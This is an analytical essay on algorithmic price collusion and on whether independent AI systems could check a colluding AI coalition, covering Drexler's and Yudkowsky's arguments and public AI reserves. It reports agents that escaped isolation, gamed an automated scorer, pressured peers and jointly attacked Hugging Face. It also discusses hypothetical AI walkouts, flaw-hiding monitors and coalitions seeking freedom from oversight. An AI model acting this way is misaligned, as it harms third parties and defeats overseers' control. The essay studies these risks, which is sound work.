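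Wu and Zeevi prove that prices reach the competitive level if sellers keep experimenting enough, or if some of them take rivals' prices into account. Sellers that account for rivals' prices also earn more than those that don't. A small public entrant might therefore need only a good model of demand to help bring prices down. However, the model rules out deliberate retaliation, because its sellers always choose the price that looks best for the current period.

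Frick's results point the other way. He gave two sellers soft actor-critic programs, which use neural networks instead of tables. A neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices, and these programs explore more in situations they have rarely encountered. They needed about 50,000 periods instead of a million. By then, one-period undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of cases tested (95% confidence interval 30 to 43%). In those cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and both prices then rose back together. Of these undercuts, 83% remained unprofitable when Frick extended them to five periods.

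The 36% figure can't by itself measure how many programs had learned to collude, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. On average, the programs captured just 30% of a perfect cartel's extra profit, far less than the Q-learning programs did. If prices were set hourly, even 50,000 periods would take nearly six years.

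The two 2026 experiments are compatible, because they tested different programs and Frick did not calculate the best long-run plan against each partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make a strong case that the original price pattern isn't enough to prove punishment. But Frick's work makes it harder to argue that learning programs never discover punishment.

### What a newcomer disturbs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained program with one from another pair. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, most of the way to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar fall when they let the programs keep learning, but prices partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If the programs set one price an hour, customers would still get more than a year of lower prices. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points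 out that customers' losses depend on how long high prices last as well as how high they are.

This suggests that a public entrant could disrupt programs that had learned only to deal with each other, even if it sold very little. But the strangers in these tests replaced a seller rather than joining as a third, and they had no public purpose. When Frick trained three sellers together, their share of the cartel profit was 25%, compared with 30% for two, which is a small improvement for customers. In *Unleashing the predators*, Lambin and Abada warn that pricing programs may make entry less effective, even if nobody designed them to keep newcomers out.

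### Remedies that add no competitor

A marketplace can make undercutting more tempting without selling anything itself. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules that steer buyers towards cheaper sellers. Suppose that buyers in Calvano's market saw only the cheaper product, or both if the prices were equal. A seller that undercut the cartel price would earn 64% more for one period, compared with 22% under the ordinary rules. But a price war would also be harsher, because a seller that charged even slightly more than its rival would lose every customer, and the price would fall to cost. The two effects almost cancel, so the patience threshold stays at about 0.39.

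The marketplace could do better by protecting the seller that undercuts. If it showed buyers only that seller for 19 periods, whatever the rival then charged, undercutting would be profitable even for a seller that gave the next period's profit a weight of 0.95. Buyers would have less choice during those periods. The marketplace would also need the power to decide what buyers see, which Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, regard as a limitation of such rules. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, also stress how much a platform's recommendations shape competition between pricing programs. A platform that takes a commission on each sale may not want lower prices.

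A regulator could instead compensate the seller for undercutting. In the rebuilt Calvano market, a one-period undercut gained the seller 0.035 on average but cost it 0.208 in later profits, after discounting. A payment of 0.173, a little over half of one period's profit, would make up the difference. The regulator would have to stop sellers from taking turns undercutting each other just to collect the payment.

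Steering and payments both work by making undercutting profitable. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a well-planned series of price cuts was already profitable, but the programs never tried it. An extra reward won't help a program that has stopped exploring, so these remedies, like the public teacher, would work best during training.

Sivachandran and Paleja propose changing how pricing programs are trained. Their method penalises a program when its choices depend on whether its rival has just undercut it, and also nudges it towards competitive behaviour. The method substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets, whether sellers chose prices or quantities. Because it combines the penalty with the nudge, its success doesn't prove that punishing rivals for undercutting had kept prices up. Firms would also have to install a penalty that lowers their own profits.

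### Language models and more capable systems

Sellers can now also use a large language model to set their prices. Sivachandran and Paleja cite recent work in which language-model agents colluded in strategic settings. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about business, so it may not need a million periods to learn that price wars reduce profits. If so, insufficient exploration would be a less convincing explanation for its high prices.

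Wu and Zeevi cite a 2026 result that sellers who share an AI model can end up with high prices because the model makes their prices move together, much as in Wu and Zeevi's own example with demand of 2.5. A public entrant that licensed the same model as its rivals might therefore do little to lower prices.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, one of a family of methods that developers use to fine-tune language models. Programs trained this way captured more than 80% of the cartel profit in about 5,000 periods, but they did so by charging high prices whatever their rivals did. A public competitor should be able to undercut such a program easily, because the program would not retaliate. But Frick tested small pricing programs, and a language model trained the same way might respond quite differently.

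The simulated markets leave out much of what determines whether a public competitor is useful in practice. In Frick's simulations, sellers have identical costs, unlimited capacity and predictable demand. No firm can enter or leave, so the simulations can't show whether the threat of entry would restrain sellers. The battery experiments did include a public player, but they tested simple programs that did not account for competitors.

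The experiments also conflict on the effects of better technology. Abada and colleagues' sophisticated programs stopped colluding, while some of Frick's learned to punish undercutting much faster than Q-learning could. Neither result is strong evidence about systems that can plan, communicate or bargain with people. A Q-learning program cannot represent the fact that a public participant will leave when training ends. A more capable system might, and it could compete while the participant was watching and raise its prices afterwards.

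## Whether independent AI systems would break up an AI coalition: the argument since 2019

AI systems more capable than simple pricing programs might negotiate, make promises or threaten to stop work. The debate over whether such systems would act together against people, and whether a few outsiders could stop them, has been mostly theoretical. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case that people could prevent such collusion.

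### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considered AI systems that answer questions better than any person could. People might be unable to check the answers themselves, so they would want the systems to check one another. The usual objection was that the systems would collude to confirm each other's false answers. Drexler replied that collusion is less likely to succeed the more systems there are and the more they differ in ability, knowledge, situation and role.

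Drexler expected collusion to be harder when the participants are numerous and have opposing aims, when each acts only once and mostly unobserved, when they don't know that others are in the same position, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. Many of these conditions would be familiar to an economist who studies cartels. An ordinary cartel holds together because its members can punish defection, but a system that remembers nothing from earlier tasks can't punish another for an earlier defection.

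Drexler thought developers would want most of these arrangements anyway. Several different systems are likely to find a better answer than one, and it helps to have others look for mistakes. Developers also have practical reasons to reuse a fixed model from one problem to the next, and to give each system only the information its task requires. Drexler may have been too optimistic about ordinary software companies, which often neglect worthwhile security measures.

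His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), applies the idea to whole projects. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to point out problems to the people who choose between the plans. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others report to people on its progress. The essay lists free communication as another condition that helps collusion. It also makes the weaker claim that having more participants "can make collusive cooperation more difficult".

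The weaker claim is easier to defend. Adding AI systems to a group makes a plot harder only if the plot needs the added systems too. A dictator may keep his inner circle small because a plotter in a large one can find enough allies for a coup without winning over everyone in it. Suppose that one AI system in ten would join a plot, and that each decides independently. If the plot needs every system in the group, the chance that all would join is 1% with two systems and one in ten billion with ten. If it needs any three, the chance is about 7% with ten systems and more than 99% with a hundred.

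### Checks and balances

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes the United States Constitution as its model. The Constitution set institutions against each other so that none could dominate, and the institute hopes a large variety of AI systems would restrain one another in the same way. It traces the idea to Drexler, who suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control other AI systems. But constitutional checks depend on politicians finding it hard to conspire, and AI systems may find it easier. The institute cites an experiment in which one AI system passed confidential news about a company to another in a remark that meant nothing to human readers.

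Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, focused more on what each system would gain. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he observed that a system trained to produce answers people like may have a reason to hide a flaw, while a system that succeeds only by exposing flaws has a reason to report it. If several systems compete and each succeeds only by finding a flaw the others missed, keeping quiet is risky for any of them. Competition authorities use a similar incentive when they waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Karnofsky also suggested making the systems different enough that none could be sure what another would do.

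Karnofsky gave two ways this might fail. The systems that look for flaws might serve their own long-term aims better by hiding the worst ones. Or two systems might accuse each other of deceit in an argument too hard for people to judge, much as an eight-year-old might struggle to tell which of two adults was lying. He also worried that if the checks worked, people might be encouraged to keep building more capable systems, until the systems coordinated so well that the checks failed without anyone noticing. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

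### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that schemes of this kind underestimate the systems. If twenty of them are much more intelligent than people, and all twenty would do better by cooperating, he considers it arrogant to expect that they won't find a way to do so, even though people may not see one.

The systems would not need to share aims to cooperate. Suppose two of them want to use the world's resources for different purposes, and people will shut both down unless the systems work together. Each should prefer an even chance of getting its way to no chance. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their aims were exact opposites, so that anything good for one was equally bad for the other. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods are precise enough to produce such a pair.

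He also explained why the systems might leave people out of the bargain. Advanced systems could work out how the others reason, and cooperate with those they expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't take part because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could, they wouldn't need rival systems, since they could make a reliable bargain with a single one.

Others answered that this ability could also help humanity. If some systems cared even partly about human interests, they could recognise each other and form an alliance against those that didn't. An independent system would then have a reason to stay out of a hostile coalition. But this assumes developers have already partly succeeded in giving AI systems good aims, and checks and balances were attractive because they might work even if developers had failed.

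Yudkowsky accepted that people could probably keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but asked what good it would do if somebody built stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to design and test defences, so that whatever the stronger ones planned would have little effect. Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to have AI systems police each other, because they would have to learn about other minds and deception. An independent system that could anticipate a coalition's tactics could also use them for itself.

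Drexler and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Drexler claimed that some arrangements would resist collusion, so one that fails to would not refute him. In 2019 he agreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that nobody had yet made an explicit argument for the opposite view. Yudkowsky did not offer a proof either, but he doubted that people would find a working arrangement in time, using systems whose inner workings they barely understood.

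### A walkout in numbers

This example uses invented figures and comes from none of these writers. Suppose an AI coalition threatens to stop work, and people would lose 100 if it did. If the two sides split that stake equally, people concede 50 to keep the systems working. If an independent system could do 40% of the work, people would lose only 60 in a walkout, so they would concede 30. The independent system reduces the concession by 20 without being used, much as an idle public plant can hold down a cartel's price.

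If the independent system joins the walkout, the stake returns to 100 and the concession to 50, so a single defection removes the whole gain. The coalition would therefore pay up to 20 to recruit the system, and people would pay as much to keep it, because they lose whatever the coalition gains.

A second independent system that could do the same 40% of the work would make people safer. The coalition would then gain nothing by recruiting only one. If each system would join for 12, it is worth paying 12 to gain 20, but not worth paying 24 for both. (This fails if the two systems are so similar that they always make the same choice.)

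Larger numbers can also weaken the coalition from inside. Suppose any one member could end the walkout by going back to work. If a coalition of two split a concession of 50 equally, each member would get 25, so people would have to offer more than 25 to win one over. With ten members, each would get only 5, so an offer of 6 could win one over and save people 44. The coalition could promise that member more, but the other nine would have the same reason to ask for more.

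This arithmetic supports a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. Some people who follow the debate think a large, carefully designed group of AI systems could resist collusion, but a pair probably couldn't. They expect that two extremely capable systems debating in front of a human judge would almost always end up cooperating.

### Payments, promises and rival offers

An offer of 6 works only if people control something the system values. Drexler's proposal assumes that developers can choose each system's role and decide what information it receives. Yudkowsky worries that training may leave a system with aims that nobody chose or can detect, in which case people won't know what to offer. A threat might work instead. If people shut down every system they catch lying, one honest system among twenty endangers the other nineteen. But the threat also gives all twenty a reason to take that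 power away from people.

The ability to make binding promises could matter even more. Members of an illegal cartel rely on retaliation because they can't enforce their agreement in court. AI systems that could inspect each other's programs, or reliably predict each other's choices, might not need retaliation. Erasing their memories would not stop them from colluding, because each could cooperate with an unfamiliar system it would never encounter again. Each would still have to verify that the program it had inspected was the one the other system was running.

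Drexler considered a similar possibility in 2019, arguing that a system clever enough to deduce that others like itself existed would also deduce that some systems, including its judges and competitors, were unlike it. It would then see that collusion was risky or impossible. This is a good answer if the judges have opposing aims, but judges that have only been given opposing jobs might still prefer to collude.

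People also have trouble making believable promises. Once an independent system has ended a walkout, people need it less and might not pay it. A system that foresees this will discount the offer, just as the cartel in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model had no reason to trust the government's promise to go on storing its product.

The coalition may also offer an outsider more than people can. In the walkout example neither side would pay more than 20, but a coalition could promise freedom from human oversight, which people can't offer to a system that is meant to answer to them. However, people already control the computers and the electricity, while the coalition may be able to deliver its reward only if it wins. If it has one chance in ten of winning, a promised reward of 100 is worth 10, and less if losing means being shut down. The promise becomes more valuable as the coalition's chances improve,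 so an independent system might stay loyal to people in minor disputes but join the coalition in the most important one.

### The Hugging Face incident

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that many AI systems would work to stop the occasional bad one, and the Foresight Institute quotes him with approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents behaved differently from what he had predicted.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking ability and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

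The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They found that the test accidentally included impossible tasks, and that many agents given those tasks looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

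The other 500 agents on the board did not necessarily refuse to join the attack. The investigators identified 533 agents that were active there at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, so at most 53 held back, and some of those may have joined later. Most of the 500 must therefore have arrived too late to be in that group or stopped before the attack began. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board don't show refusal either, since most of them probably never found it.

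At least one agent did refuse, after concluding that another was doing something malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial guide to the case, at least twenty agents considered whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three thought about warning people, but METR found no evidence that any did. An agent that stayed out made little difference, because the attackers didn't need it. Activity dropped on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of all the main organisers the investigators identified. By then the attack had produced little that would help the agents trick the scorer.

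Most of the conditions that Drexler thought would disrupt collusion were missing:

| Condition that should disrupt collusion | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The plan needs many participants | About 700 took part, but no particular agent was essential |
| One defector can ruin it | At least one agent refused, and the attack continued |
| The systems have different histories and aims | One developer made all of them, and many wanted to trick the same scorer |
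| They can't communicate freely | OpenAI meant to isolate them, but they found a shared message board |
| Each makes one decision that others can't see | They worked together for days and shared their results |
| They don't know that others are in the same position | They told each other about their tasks |

The incident is good evidence that having a large number of agents is not enough to prevent collusion. It also casts doubt on Drexler's assumption that developers can control what information reaches each system. However, he had in mind systems that answer separate questions, while these agents worked for long periods with access to software tools.

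It is much weaker evidence about systems that differ from one another. OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the board and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues report that 1,074 came from one internal model and 122 from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not include a system from a different developer, which might have been less likely to treat these agents as its peers.

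Cartel theory does not explain some of the agents' behaviour well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. An agent that is about to stop running has no retaliation to fear and no share of future gains to protect, so the patience threshold can't explain its loyalty. These agents seem to have been willing to help others like themselves. If an independent system had the same inclination, a coalition might be able to recruit it without offering anything in return.

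The details call for some caution because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not demanding concessions from people. Their scores depended on completing the hacking task, so they had nothing to gain by refusing to join the attack or by warning someone. An independent system whose job was to refuse and to warn people might have acted differently.

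## What a standing independent AI system would need, and what governments have built

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the company defended itself with help from GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, the Chinese company Z.ai. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that systems able to stop one attack could fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this was overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

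Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published it the month before. A government that wanted to count on such help would need a system that could do the work, was separate from the systems it was meant to check, was ready to run, and was under reliable control.

### Ability: months behind, and more on the hardest work

Open-weight models are the easiest outsiders to obtain. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy. The best models are closed, meaning only their developers hold the parameters.

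Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. From January to May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by four months on average, or 8 points. The four-month figure is generous to open models, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled results. When the open model needed a higher score to count, the lag was six months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

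The British government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, both nearer seven months than four.

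| Published | What the test measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

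These tests differ too much to show whether the gap is growing. AISI thought it had narrowed, since open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025. But the true gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although some private testers may have used hosting services that made the open models perform worse. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and those models could be part of a coalition too.

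A lag of a few months would matter little for work that companies already gave to AI systems a year ago. If a model could do payroll then, an open model can probably do it now. The lag would matter more for long jobs and for work that only the newest systems can do.

The walkout example in the previous section assumed that an independent system able to do 40% of the work would prevent 40% of the loss. Many jobs don't divide like that, because a system that completes only the first third of a job has not replaced a third of it. In AISI's simulated attack, which has 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before it stalled. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one with 97% reliability per step finishes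 fewer than 5%.

Later open models have also struggled with the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If a coalition refused only to defend software against the newest attacks, an open model nearly as good on average might help little. Anyone planning a reserve would do better to list the work people can't go without and test the independent system on each item.

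### Separateness: the same mistakes

A second AI system is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens across more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two of the 71 models tested were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

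Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. Accurate models in general also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though neither company had publicly described any connection. The two systems may be nearly the same, so a customer who bought one as a backup for the other might gain little protection.

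Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Their measure of similarity excludes the agreement expected simply because two models are often right. Models in the more capable bands made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of others, and the markers favoured models similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama was better. An AI system set to watch others could likewise be lenient towards those similar to it, without any intent to favour them.

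Newer models show the pattern more strongly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, and a standard formula converts it into the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information:

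effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For these three, the result is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right about two thirds of the time, compared with 92% for the three leading models and 50% for guessing. This suggests a trade-off in choosing an independent system, because the models most different from the leaders are also the least able to replace them.

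Two AI systems can evidently be independent at one task and not at another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while eight other models were at 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between earlier versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

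Adding more systems does not always help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 developers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). That is about twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 cases leave considerable uncertainty. Such shared failures matter if people want the independent system to catch false answers, but they matter less in a walkout, since a coalition can't withhold work that none of its members can do.

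None of these studies measured loyalty. AI systems that make the same mistakes won't necessarily collude, just as two students who learned from the same faulty textbook won't necessarily cheat together. Whether a system would join a coalition depends on what its training led it to pursue and what the coalition could offer it. Two systems could give different answers to chemistry questions and still both seek less supervision. The narrower risk from similar errors is that a message that misleads one system may also mislead the other. Goel and colleagues also mention that similarity might help AI agents cooperate and scheme.

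### Separateness: borrowed training and shared machines

A weaker developer can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and it did not accuse Z.ai. If the accusation is true, though, some of the most likely outsiders have trained their models partly on the outputs of a system they might have to check.

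Models sometimes pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to answer like a cat lover. As the paper's title indicates, the effect may come from LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. In the original 2025 experiments, the effect also generally failed to appear when the teacher and student started from different models. The risk is therefore greater for a government that adapts a company's existing model than for one that trains its own from scratch.

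Most advanced AI systems run on chips that Nvidia designs, as do many public supercomputers. This dependence is slow to do harm, because chips already installed keep working if the supplier stops deliveries. Renting space in a data centre that coalition members help to operate is more dangerous, because they might be able to stop the independent system on the first day of a walkout.

### Readiness: in reserve or in daily use

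Unlike oil in a government reserve, a stored AI model can be used without running out, but it does go out of date. If the best open model is four months behind closed models when officials store it, and closed models keep improving at the same pace, it will be sixteen months behind a year later. Officials can download a newer model, but then they have to test that one too.

The model also needs computers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coalition's work keeps 50,000 chips busy. A reserve with an equally good model and 1,000 chips could do 2% of that work. To do 40% it would need 20,000 chips, and if each cost $10,000 a year including its building and maintenance, the public would pay $200 million a year to keep them on standby. Most of the expense is in having the machines free when people need them, because running the model is comparatively cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking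 attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A government could reduce that expense by using the computers for science in normal times and reserving the right to take them over in an emergency. Smaller machines could handle simpler work, since Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best systems from a year or less earlier.

A system in daily use has already shown its customers that it works, and they know how to switch to it. At least one pharmacist in California didn't know about the state's cheap insulin, and a hospital in the middle of an AI walkout would have less time to find a substitute. But daily use also brings the independent system into contact with the systems it may have to oppose, which could try to recruit it. On the message board in July 2026, agents recruited others that were already there. Keeping a model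 switched off prevents recruitment, but then customers haven't seen it do the job.

Operators could combine the two by giving one copy a small share of ordinary work, to learn where it fails, and keeping an unused copy offline. If the working copy began to behave strangely, they could replace it with the unused one. This protects against problems the system picked up in service, but not against a fault in the original.

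### Control: who gives the orders, and who pays

AISI points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. This helps a government that depends on the model, because the developer can't change the government's copy or cut off the supply, the way New Zealand's insurers tried to cut off State Fire's reinsurance. But the government controls only its own copy, so anyone else, including members of a hostile coalition, can run another and remove its safeguards.

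The official who directs an independent AI system becomes a danger, because a capable system with no company's restrictions on it could also be used for surveillance or against political opponents. One protection would be requiring two bodies to agree before anyone used the system on a large scale, with auditors able to see every instruction. Waiting for agreement would slow the system down in an emergency, so the rules would have to specify in advance which tasks it could start immediately.

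The system's funding could also compromise it. If it depended on a yearly vote, legislators might decide after a few quiet years that it was a waste, much as the Navy's armour plant lost its purpose in peacetime. If it depended on selling services, its managers would have a reason to protect its prices and customers, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did once it had large debts. Relying on donated computer time from AI companies would let those companies easily weaken it.

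The systems that the independent system is meant to check could influence it more directly through its training. Hossain and colleagues note that developers now commonly use language models to decide which of two responses is better, then train other models on those decisions. If closed models made these decisions for the independent system, they would help shape a system meant to oppose them. Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models like themselves, so they could gradually make the independent system more like the rest even if nobody intended it.

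### What governments have built

Switzerland has come closest to building a public, independent AI system. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than 1,000 languages. They published the training data and methods along with the parameters, so others can examine what went into it. They aimed to support research, promote openness and better serve neglected languages.

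Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026, and about a tenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5. Yet Apertus did not rank with the leading open models when it came out. A small country can evidently pay for the computing, and the gap between Apertus and those models probably comes from data, design and the later stages of training.

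The United States chose to share computing resources instead of building a model. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began in January 2024 as a pilot giving researchers and students access to computing, data and AI models. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot relied largely on existing agency programmes and contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the National Science Foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, at an expected cost of up to $35 million. The programme may serve researchers well, but because it relies on AI companies' contributions, it is badly placed to replace their systems in a dispute.

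California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A state law of September 2025 created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster for safe, fair and sustainable AI, preferably within the University of California. This part of the law depends on the legislature providing the money. The law set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for a report on the design, so even on schedule, CalCompute would have produced only a plan by the end of 2026.

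Europe has far more hardware. By October 2025 the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which opened that September, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. The European Commission also planned up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion investment fund and private partners. These projects are meant to make European companies more competitive and less dependent on American ones. They could supply the machines for a reserve if governments secured the right to interrupt paying users' work.

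The proposals closest to the older public competitors are for a "public option", a government service that customers can choose instead of a private one. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for public cloud computing as a counterweight to the few firms that dominate the market. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have called for AI models that governments build and the public can hold to account. The reasoning resembles Roosevelt's, but these proposals are aimed at the power of companies. Neither they nor the programmes in Switzerland, the United States, California and Europe were meant to check AI systems that act together.

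### One more possible conspirator

Building an independent system for that purpose might make matters worse, because a coalition could recruit it. In the walkout example, a disloyal system left people no worse off than having no system. But if people also relied on it for extra work worth 10 and it joined the coalition, the stake would rise from 100 to 110 and the concession from 50 to 55. People would gain 20 from a loyal system and lose 5 from a disloyal one, so it would be worth having if the chance of loyalty was greater than one in five.

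The calculation changes if the system brings the coalition something it lacked. A public data centre that no company can switch off would be useful to a coalition for the same reason it is useful to people. If the harm to people from losing it were 200 instead of 5, they would need to be about 91% sure of the system's loyalty. Officials could reduce that harm by ensuring that only humans can operate the power supply and network connections.

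Supporters could also reply that an open model adds little to the danger, since a coalition with its own computers could already download it. If the model is some months behind the leading ones, it is less useful to the coalition, as well as a weaker substitute for those models. This is a fair defence of using existing models, but it gives little support to spending public money on building a stronger one.

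A more cautious plan would use narrow systems, each built for one essential job, such as scheduling hospital staff or balancing a power grid. A coalition would gain little by winning over a scheduling program, and testers could check it far more thoroughly than a general system. But somebody would have to choose the jobs before the walkout, and narrow systems would help least with the new and difficult work for which people most need the best AI.
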